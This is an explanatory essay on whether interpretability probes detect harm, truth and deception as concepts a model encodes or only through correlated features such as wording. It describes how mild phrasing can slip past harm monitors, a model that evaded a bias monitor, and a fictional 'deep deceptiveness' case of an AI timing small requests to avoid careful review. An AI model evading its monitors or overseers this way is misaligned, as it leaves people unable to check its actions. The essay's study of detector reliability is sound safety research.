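# Whether interpretability probes can detect concepts a model encodes only through correlated features

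## What a probe is, and two ways it can succeed

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the text the network is processing. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or related to safety, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is a lie. Training changes only the classifier, not the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to about 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Probes have since become a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to detect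 misuse of Gemini, the company's main language model.

A probe can predict harm well for two different reasons. The network may have a variable for harm, which the probe has found. Or the network may have no such variable, and the probe may be predicting harm from features that correlate with it in the training data, such as violent vocabulary.

### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are nearly all transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Its attention module brings in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector of one token at a time. This running vector is the residual stream. If one leaves out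 some rescaling steps, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, its value after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are what each layer adds. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Later layers take only these activations as input, so if the network tracks harm at all, the activations should contain some trace of it.

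A concept need not be encoded in a single entry of the activation. Barez and colleagues explain that single units of a network often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a particular combination of all the entries, along which the activation moves when the concept is present.

### Building and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w · h + b. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The list of weights w is the probe's direction. There are two common methods for choosing w.

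Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a paper on content filters, uses a typical recipe. It fits a logistic regression to the raw residual stream vectors at the last token of 200 labelled examples, and uses the signed distance from the resulting boundary as the score.

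A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. It is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) calls this probe "training-free" for that reason.

The two methods can return different directions from the same data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression may separate the classes better where their averages are a poor guide. But the direction that separates the classes best is not always the concept's own direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not quite at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth's to cancel the interference, while difference of means recovers the truth direction.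 This example depends on the other feature varying independently of truth. If that feature is correlated with truth in the training data, difference of means picks it up too, because w includes whatever differs on average between the two classes.

A monitor has to produce one verdict for a text with many tokens. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the score over all tokens and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. This adds very little computation, since the network has already computed the activations in normal operation. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost.

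Accuracy is the share of examples on the right side of the threshold. AUROC, the other usual measure, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every negative example above every positive one. Researchers compute both measures on examples kept out of training, because a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can often sort those examples perfectly whatever their labels are.

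A network could encode some concepts in a form that a linear probe can't detect, because the probe only computes a weighted sum. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, set out this case for more flexible probes. But a flexible enough probe can memorise its task or compute the property itself, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it can still add correlated features together, so it can succeed on a concept that the network encodes only through those features.

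### Harm, falsehood, lies and deception

The concepts that safety researchers most want to detect are easy to confuse. A request is harmful if a useful answer would help someone hurt others. Its vocabulary is not enough to determine this. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with a cyber-attack look very similar to requests from people defending their own systems.

A statement is false if it does not fit the facts, but whether it is a lie depends on what the speaker thinks. Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, and the traditional one requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also gives a simpler definition from the philosopher Don Fallis: "you lie when you assert something that you believe to be false". Work on AI lie detectors has mostly used this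 one. Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, by any means.

Lying, deceiving and saying something false don't always occur together. In a story by Sartre that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the man is there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. If John draws the wrong conclusion, she has deceived him without lying or saying anything false. An honest mistake is a false statement, but it is neither a lie nor a deception.

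It is also unclear what a language model believes, since it can play a conspiracy theorist as readily as a scientist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) stipulates that a model believes whatever its default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even during role-play. Other definitions would be defensible, and a probe could do well under one and badly under another.

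In an ordinary collection of honest and dishonest answers, lies tend to be false and false answers tend to be misleading, so a probe trained on lies may have learned to detect falsity instead. Lying, being false and being misleading can each be a correlated feature of the others, and surface features such as wording can also correlate with them.

### Explicit and implicit encoding

A network encodes a concept explicitly if it has a variable, which for a linear probe would be a direction, that tracks the concept even when the features usually correlated with it do not. It encodes the concept implicitly if a probe can predict the concept from the activations, but only through features that represent other things. A probe can therefore succeed either by reading out an explicit encoding or by reconstructing the concept from correlated features.

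There is also the matter of whether the network acts on what it encodes. A harm probe with a high score is compatible with any of these situations:

- The network has a variable for harm and uses it, say in settling whether to refuse the request.
- The network has a variable for harm, but refusal depends on something else.
- The network has no variable for harm, and the probe combines features such as weapon vocabulary and the phrasing of instructions.

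Researchers have often inferred the first of these directly from a good score. Davies and Khakzar state the strong form of this assumption, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from its activations. The inference from prediction to use can fail in two ways. One is that a model may encode a concept without using it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) stresses that a linear probe may recover a concept from some layer even though the concept plays no part in the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues explain why this might happen: an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The other is that a probe may detect only a correlate of the concept. Marks and Tegmark raise this worry about some early truth probes, which may have found features that merely correlate with truth in their training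 data.

How much it matters that a model doesn't use a variable depends on what the probe is for. Explaining why a model refused a request requires evidence that the variable contributed to the refusal. The probe's score can't establish that; it requires an intervention, such as removing the direction or adding to it. A probe used only as an alarm doesn't need this evidence, but it does need the model to have a variable that tracks harm. A probe that reads out such a variable will track harm too, whatever the network does with it.

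Implicit encoding is still informative. *Representation in large language models (2025)* points out that a probe that relies on a substitute feature still shows that the activations carry information about the target, though indirectly, and adds that "Not all correlations are spurious". It gives the example of vision, where cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns on the retina and the brain uses their firing as information about objects. An explicit harm variable would also rest on features that correlate with harm, because a network could only compute it from words and phrasing. It would count as an explicit harm variable if it stayed accurate when the usual features were missing.

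### An invented example

The following probe and all its numbers are invented. Its two surface patterns, trigger words and instruction phrasing, come from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which investigates them in real harm probes.

Suppose a model has no variable for harm. One entry of its activation is 1 if the text contains a weapon word, another is 1 if the text asks for steps, and each is 0 otherwise. A researcher collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

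| The request contains | Harmful | Harmless | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon word and a request for steps | 92 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A weapon word only | 4 | 2 | 0.93 |
| A request for steps only | 4 | 47 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The researcher computes each weight as a difference of means. The weapon entry averages 0.96 over the harmful requests and 0.03 over the harmless ones, so its weight is 0.93. The steps entry averages 0.96 and 0.48, so its weight is 0.48. The researcher sets the threshold at 0.81, halfway between the average scores of the two classes. The probe classifies 193 of the 200 requests correctly, an accuracy of 96.5%, and its AUROC is 0.98.

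Suppose a user pastes in a news report about a seized shipment of rifles and asks for a shorter version. The text has a weapon word and no request for steps, so it scores 0.93 and the probe flags it. Another user asks, in mild language, for a step-by-step way to get a confused grandmother to sign over her house. That request scores 0.48 and passes. On a test set containing only such reports and requests, every harmless text would score higher than every harmful one, and the AUROC would be 0. A test set like this, in which a suspected correlated feature appears exactly when the concept is absent, is a confounder test.

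The researcher's own figures would not have revealed the problem. Another 200 requests from the same source would contain the same mixture of weapon words and requests for steps, so the probe would again score around 96%. Held-out data of this kind can expose a probe that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a correlation, because the correlation holds in that data too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) likewise distinguish two ways a probe can fail. Accuracy is poor if the activations hold no linear information about the concept, but it can stay high if the probe has learned correlated features. This is a problem for a safety monitor, because the people it is meant to catch have good reason to choose mild words.

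Suppose next that the model does have a harm variable, a third entry that is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. Difference of means gives this entry a weight of 1.00 and leaves the other two weights unchanged, and the threshold moves to 1.31. The probe now correctly passes the news report (0.93) and flags the request about the grandmother (1.48), but it still flags a harmless question about the steps for cleaning a hunting rifle (1.41). This probe partly reads out harm and partly reconstructs it from the surface features. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights would do better here and use the harm entry alone, because the training set contains one harmless request with both surface features, and only the harm entry separates it from the harmful ones.

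So the probe's mistake about the rifle would be poor evidence that the model lacks a concept of harm. In this version the model has one, and the mistake comes from the training data and how the researcher chose the weights.

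## Would a model represent harm or deception as such?

The invented model had a harm variable by stipulation. With a real model, someone has to judge whether a direction stands for harm or for something that usually comes with it. This is an instance of the old philosophical question of what makes an internal state stand for anything, which several philosophers have recently taken up for language models.

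### Three conditions for representing a property

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

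A probe can test the first condition. Harding measures information by how much an activation h reduces uncertainty about a label Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one sees the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so it sets a lower bound on how much information the activation carries about Z. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about harm. Carrying information about harm is a weak condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire, and the invented probe for weapon words and requests for steps would also meet the condition.

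To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher edits the activation so that plausible probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural brings both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99%, the edit has damaged something else.

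Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation to represent a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical. The same test would distinguish a model's mistakes about harm from a probe's. If a model refuses to shorten the news report about rifles, but complies when its supposed harm variable is set to "harmless", the model had misclassified the report. If the edit changes only the probe's score, there is no evidence that the model misclassified it.

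*Representation in large language models* drops the third condition as unnecessary. The practical difficulty is editing one property without changing others, because properties such as harm and weapon vocabulary are correlated in the data. Harding replies that correlated properties can still occupy different parts of the activation, so an edit to one need not change the other. But researchers can control only for properties that someone has thought of, and Harding expects some of the relevant ones to be "alien", with no obvious human equivalent.

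### Beliefs, and a correlate that no test can separate

A detector of lies or deception needs an account of belief in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, all of them matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they survive rephrasing and fit together logically. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it is not.
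- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Asked what to take out in the rain, it might choose a newspaper over an umbrella once a researcher has pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood.

High accuracy doesn't by itself show that a probe detects truth, because the test questions need settled answers, and on settled questions other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by the scientific community. In earlier work, they retested a truth probe that scored over 80% on common facts, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Adding negations is easy, but most other correlates of truth are harder to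 remove from a dataset. Requiring the probe's outputs to be coherent doesn't rule them out either, since what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent.

The extreme case is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which AI safety researchers posed in 2021. Suppose a model audits company accounts, and people train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about the accounts from the model's activations, using cases they have checked. The reporter might learn to translate the information in the activations, or it might learn to predict what a human checker would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in training because the checkers were right about every case. They differ only when a fraud is good enough to fool the checkers, and nobody has correct labels for those cases.

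What a human would believe is correlated with what is true, and no confounder test can fully separate the two. Researchers can build a partial test by training a probe on labels from people who lack some of the evidence and testing it on labels from people who have it. A probe that passes has learned more than what the first group would believe, but it may still be tracking what the second group would believe rather than the truth. Intervening on the model might not settle the question either, because tracking both what is true and what people think is true would help a model predict human writing, and it may use both. Similarly, a probe for harm may track what a labeller would call harmful, including the labeller's mistakes.

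### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain activity to predict what a person is looking at, and many conclude that the activity represents whatever the classifier predicts. The neuroimaging paper *Canonical template tracking* explicitly draws this conclusion, treating above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

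The main argument for the dictum is that a linear classifier resembles a simple model of a neuron, which also adds up weighted inputs, so the brain should be able to extract the information if the classifier can. Some neuroscientists define a property as explicitly represented if a weighted sum can recover it. That definition is weaker than the definition of explicit encoding above, and the invented model without a harm variable would come close to meeting it.

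Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In the primary visual cortex, a classifier can identify from a scan which way the lines in a pattern slant. The brain codes slant there in columns of cells about 2 mm across, but a typical scan is too coarse to resolve them because each of its points is more than 2 mm wide. The classifier may be using uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the area maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. In one study, classifiers predicted the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from an area that specialises in motion.

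Failure to decode a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. For example, scans of a face-processing region in macaques did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single cells showed that the region strongly represents identity.

Some of these problems don't apply to language models. Researchers can record every entry of an activation exactly, without the blur of a scanner, and can edit it and rerun the model. But a linear probe on thousands of entries can still use any difference that helps it separate the examples. Harmful and harmless requests use different words, and even a layer with random weights would usually preserve some of that difference in its activations. A direction that separates the two sets may therefore reflect a difference in the data rather than a variable the model computes with.

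A neuroscience experiment described by Ritchie and colleagues suggests a better test. People had to tell shapes apart, and researchers could decode the shape category from two visual areas, but decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly in only one of the two. That area is the better candidate for driving the answers. By the same reasoning, a probe score that tracks a model's own errors is better evidence that the model uses the information than one that tracks the correct labels. It still isn't conclusive, because a brain region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does.

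### Why a model might have a variable for harm or honesty

The basic argument for expecting a model to represent deception as such is that doing so would be useful. When a seller in a novel promises that a car has never been in an accident, the next chapter depends on whether this is true and whether the seller knows it. A network that tracks both will predict the text better. Some sceptics object that a language model only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track truth in some domains.

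Safety training adds another incentive, because a model rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones does better if it can tell them apart. But like a probe, the network only has to separate the examples it is trained on. If a weapon word and a request for steps were enough to earn the reward, the network could learn that shortcut too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models vary widely in whether they reason about a refusal or react to a trigger. The best reason to expect more of the network than of a probe is that a large model trains on far more text, and more varied text, than the few hundred examples behind a typical probe, so fewer shortcuts will work throughout.

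A detector might be able to catch lies even if the model has no variable for lying. If the model has a variable for whether it believes a statement, the detector could compare that variable with what the model asserts. This would miss deception by true statements, such as Mary's answer that her former boyfriend has been ill. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying the falsehood detector to its replies. If Mary were asked directly whether she had seen him, she would have to lie, admit it or refuse to answer.

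### Why deception may have no single marker

Deception is a relation between a speaker's belief, a statement, an aim and an audience, and a network could process each of these without computing their combination. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) describes several ways in which the mental states we attribute to a model could relate to its internal workings. In the convenient case, one variable corresponds to one mental state, as with the paper's example of the "refusal direction", which reliably triggers refusals. (Models also refuse some harmless requests, so a variable for refusal is not the same as a variable for harm.) A mental state could also consist of simpler states, or have several overlapping implementations that depend on how someone phrases a question.

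A model's deception could also be tacit, meaning that it is a regularity in behaviour with no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not have a variable for them, because each move may come from a separate search through possible continuations. Angelou and Smith recall the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Looking for a single variable behind a model's deceptive behaviour may be a similar mistake.

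AI safety researchers call a more radical version of this argument "deep deceptiveness". In the example, an AI plans laboratory experiments, and its training has suppressed every recognisably deceptive thought. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays because people review them. It can't think about avoiding review, so a general troubleshooting routine translates the scheduling problem into an abstract graph, with nodes for the staff and weights for how carefully each one checks. A standard search then finds that the AI should wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The AI has evaded its overseers, but no step was deceptive in itself. Deception would serve the AI's goals because of the situation it is in, and any sufficiently general reasoning can find and exploit that fact.

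The story is fictional and assumes abilities that a simple chatbot doesn't need. Even in the story, a probe could detect something, because the graph contains information about how carefully each person checks. But a probe for that information would also flag an AI that was honestly arranging for the most careful reviewer to see its work. The argument is therefore stronger against a universal deception marker than against detecting particular components of deception.

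A model seems more likely to have a variable for harm than for deception, because whether a request is harmful depends largely on the request itself, and developers train models directly to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms. They consider it an empirical question whether strategic deception has a shared mechanism.

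### The shortage of real examples

Testing whether a model represents deception as such requires examples of real deception, which Smith and colleagues argue researchers don't have. In such examples, a model would act *because of* the effect on someone's beliefs. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what an opponent will think. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which of these a model is doing. One model was trained to assess loan applications, with rewards for bias against certain nationalities and penalties for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past a monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities.

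Researchers often obtain deceptive answers by placing a model in a fictional scenario. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is an agent who guards a secret facility and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also narrated its rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often named an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but if Gemini was playing a role, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

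A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and after a MASK scenario, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always got the model to give its real identity. So the false statement "I am Qwen" might be a sincere error or a pretence, depending on the prompt. The convention that a model believes whatever its default persona says makes labelling possible, but it classes the statement as a lie in both cases.

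Other problems come from how researchers build the datasets. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) audited another benchmark, DeceptionBench, for *Position*, their critique of research that ascribes human-like motives to AI. They found that 18% of the benchmark's scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer.

It is hard to tell whether a probe reads a model's representation of deception or reconstructs the concept from correlated features. A probe trained on role-played deception may detect fiction, villainous characters or obedience to a script. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the probe on genuine deception outside fiction and honest speech within it, but they lack examples of genuine deception. Labels based on a model's written reasoning don't solve this problem, because they identify only the deception that the model puts into words, and a probe may learn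 to detect the wording rather than the deception.

### Jansma's argument against truth probes

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) gives an apparent proof that truth probes must fail. It adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of its own truth. The proof applies a truth probe to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores the sentence TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it scores the sentence FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong in both cases, whatever its architecture.

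Jansma also tried this on a small scale, using 120 sentences to train a probe on the model Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic sentences. Its scores on paradoxical sentences were scattered. Self-reference alone was not the cause, since the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English".

Allowing degrees of truth from 0 to 1 solves only the simplest paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it must also have the score 1 − x, so x = 1/2. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes it completely true, so its score would have to be 1. Any other score makes it false, so its score would have to be 0.

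The proof is valid, and it rules out a probe that scores every English sentence correctly. But it applies to any judge whose verdicts a sentence can describe, including a panel of human fact-checkers, so it shows nothing specific to activations. It also doesn't rule out a probe that is right about every sentence that doesn't mention the probe. A probe that may abstain can avoid error entirely. If it gives no verdict on "The probe does not score this sentence TRUE", the sentence is true and the probe has missed it, but the probe hasn't scored a sentence incorrectly. The title overstates the result, because a model could still have a direction that tracks truth in all the cases a monitor is likely to encounter.

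### When a concept consists of its parts

The distinction between reading out a concept and reconstructing it from other variables may seem to disappear for some concepts. A bachelor is an unmarried man. If a model has one variable for "unmarried" and another for "man", a probe that adds them and sets the threshold high enough to require both will identify bachelors perfectly. A separate bachelor variable seems to add nothing. If deception likewise consists of a belief, a statement, an aim and an audience, a probe that combines the model's variables for these has found deception itself.

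The best reply is that most probes combine features that correlate with a concept instead of features that are part of it. Being a man is part of being a bachelor, but weapon vocabulary is not part of being harmful. A probe that combines a concept's real components will stay accurate when the correlated features are absent, unlike a probe that relies on those features.

A linear probe can't separate lies from honest answers using only separate features for what the model believes and what it asserts. Let b be 1 if the model believes a claim and 0 if it disbelieves it, and let s be 1 if it asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. The model lies when b and s differ. A linear probe with only these two variables computes w₁b + w₂s + c. Its scores for the two kinds of lie add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its scores for the two kinds of honest answer, so it can't put both lies above a threshold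 and both honest answers below it. If a linear probe does detect both kinds of lie, and no other feature distinguishes them from honest answers, then the network has already computed the mismatch between belief and assertion.

The components must also belong to the same act. A model summarising a novel about a swindler may have active variables for the swindler's belief, false statement, selfish aim and victim. A probe that only checks whether these variables are active would flag an honest summary as deceptive.

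A probe that combined the right components in the right arrangement would detect deception as well as one that read a single variable. But someone trying to remove the deception could delete the direction for a single variable, whereas deleting the components would also damage the model's ability to track what people believe, which it needs for honest conversation.

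## What the mathematics says about decoding a concept

A probe's accuracy depends on the activations, the training examples and the method that sets the probe's weights. Results from information theory and statistics show how each can produce a high score even if the network does not explicitly encode the concept.

### Activations contain no information that the text lacks

A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the text x and nothing else, so they can't contain information about a concept that the text lacks. With Z for the label and h for the activations, as before:

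I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x)

By the data-processing inequality, a language model's activations can't contain more information about a concept than the input text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that they contain exactly as much. Activations are long lists of real numbers, and two different texts are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same ones, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from its activations. This argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

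This means we can tell whether activations contain information about harm without training a probe. If a careful reader can tell from the text that a request is harmful, the activations contain that information too. The same argument applies to a network with random weights.

The same holds for lies, even though whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, which the text may not reveal. Someone with the model's weights could in principle work out its beliefs by running it, and then decide from the text alone whether it was lying. If activations are more useful than the text for detecting lies, it is because they make this easier.

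Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can, because a weaker one gives a lower estimate. On this view, there is "no difference" between a probe learning a task and activations encoding it. They also accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the network's representations.

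The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that the argument leaves out how easily a probe can extract information. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so they can't contain less information than the word alone. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. The information must have been in BERT's activations, but the probes were less able to extract it from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction" instead of the amount of information, though they don't define it.

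### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. One first chooses a class V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. If f(Z | h) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label, then:

H_V(Z | h) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f(Z | h) for any f in V

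I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z) is the lowest expected loss that predictors in the class V can achieve without seeing the activation. V-information is the number of bits by which seeing the activation lowers that loss. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of a variable's variance that a linear prediction accounts for.

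Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted version, but it is useless to someone who can't break the code. Decryption creates usable information without adding mutual information. The layers of a network can likewise make information usable to a linear probe.

In the earlier example of belief and assertion, suppose the two variables are independent and each equals 1 half of the time. Together they contain 1 bit of information about whether the model is lying. But no logistic regression on them can do better than predicting a 50% chance of lying every time, so the V-information is 0. If a later layer adds a variable for whether belief and assertion differ, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

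For harm, high V-information is weaker evidence of a dedicated variable, because a weighted sum of surface features can predict harm well. If the 200 requests in the invented example are representative, a logistic regression on the entries for weapon words and steps obtains about 0.83 of a possible 1 bit of V-information about harm, without using any harm entry. V-information measures how easily a class of probes can extract a concept, and a concept may be easy to extract only because the features correlated with it are easy to extract.

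One response is to measure how much the activations add to a baseline of surface features. If the invented model had a harm entry, the 0.83 bits would rise to 1, and the surface features could not supply the extra 0.17. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of V-information that controls for chosen attributes in this way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts how research on probes moved in a similar direction after 2020, towards stating which class of predictors reads the activations and what the activations add to a baseline. Like Harding's edits, the baseline covers only the features that someone has thought of.

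Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled reason for starting with linear probes when choosing V. They prove that, under some technical conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). A model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which axis a concept lies on, and a good class of probes should work equally well after any such map. Among linear spaces of probes with finitely many parameters, only the polynomials up to a given degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the degree-one case. This result justifies linear probes as a class but doesn't help interpret what a particular probe has found.

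### What an untrained network can do

A linear probe may also succeed because an activation has so many entries to combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies this problem in vision models, starting from an older result about random features.

Take a network whose d features are random functions of the input, none of which ever exceeds K in size. Suppose a researcher wants to decode a variable z that is smooth, in the sense that it is a weighted average of such random functions with weights of typical size at most R. The proof has three steps:

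1. By assumption, z(x) is the average of β(ω)·ψ_ω(x) over all the possible random functions ψ_ω, where β(ω) is the weight for each function.
2. The network contains d of these functions, drawn at random. A linear readout can multiply each by its weight β(ω) and average the results, which gives a sample average in place of the full one.
3. The expected squared error of a sample average of d independent terms is at most K²R²/d.

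The error therefore approaches zero as the network gets wider, even though the network is untrained. A width of kK²R²/(εδ) is enough to decode k variables with total squared error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee can require a very wide network, such as one with 18,000 features for one variable with K = 1, R = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The result also shows only that suitable weights exist, and a few hundred labelled examples may not be enough to find them.

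In a simulation, though, a much smaller network was enough. Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables at random between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a two-layer network. They fitted a linear probe to recover the original variables. Even when the network was untrained, the probe's R² was close to 1 once the width reached about 100, so R² could not distinguish the untrained network from a trained one.

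Their main alternative, reverse predictivity, turns the prediction around. It predicts the activation f(x) from the variables z(x) and measures how much of the activation's variance this accounts for:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here W and μ are the best linear fit. Suppose an activation has k entries for the variables, each with variance 1, and M unrelated entries, each with variance s². A probe can read the variables perfectly, so the ordinary (forward) R² is 1, but the reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). With two variables and 998 unrelated entries of variance 1, the reverse R² is 0.002.

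In the simulation, the untrained network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues also trained networks to output the two variables. At width 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it, although the forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. A plausible reason is that reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty increases the share of the network's variance that comes from the variables.

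Real vision models fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues used probes to decode the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes from DINOv3, a model whose activations have 768 entries. The average forward R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights, though the latter rose to 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty. So at this width, an ordinary probe could still detect the effect of training. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R², perhaps because they represent more things besides position.

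Language models can also be compared with randomised copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, with probes on randomised copies of it. By the final layers, the probes on the trained model clearly performed better. This kind of comparison can show that training contributed something, but not whether it contributed a variable for the concept or better versions of the features correlated with it.

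Kutluozen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary conditions for a strong linear encoding, in which the chosen variables account for most of the activation's variance. A low score therefore rules out such an encoding, but a high score isn't enough to establish one. For example, if an activation contained only a weapon-word feature whose correlation with harm was 0.9, the reverse R² for harm would be 0.81.

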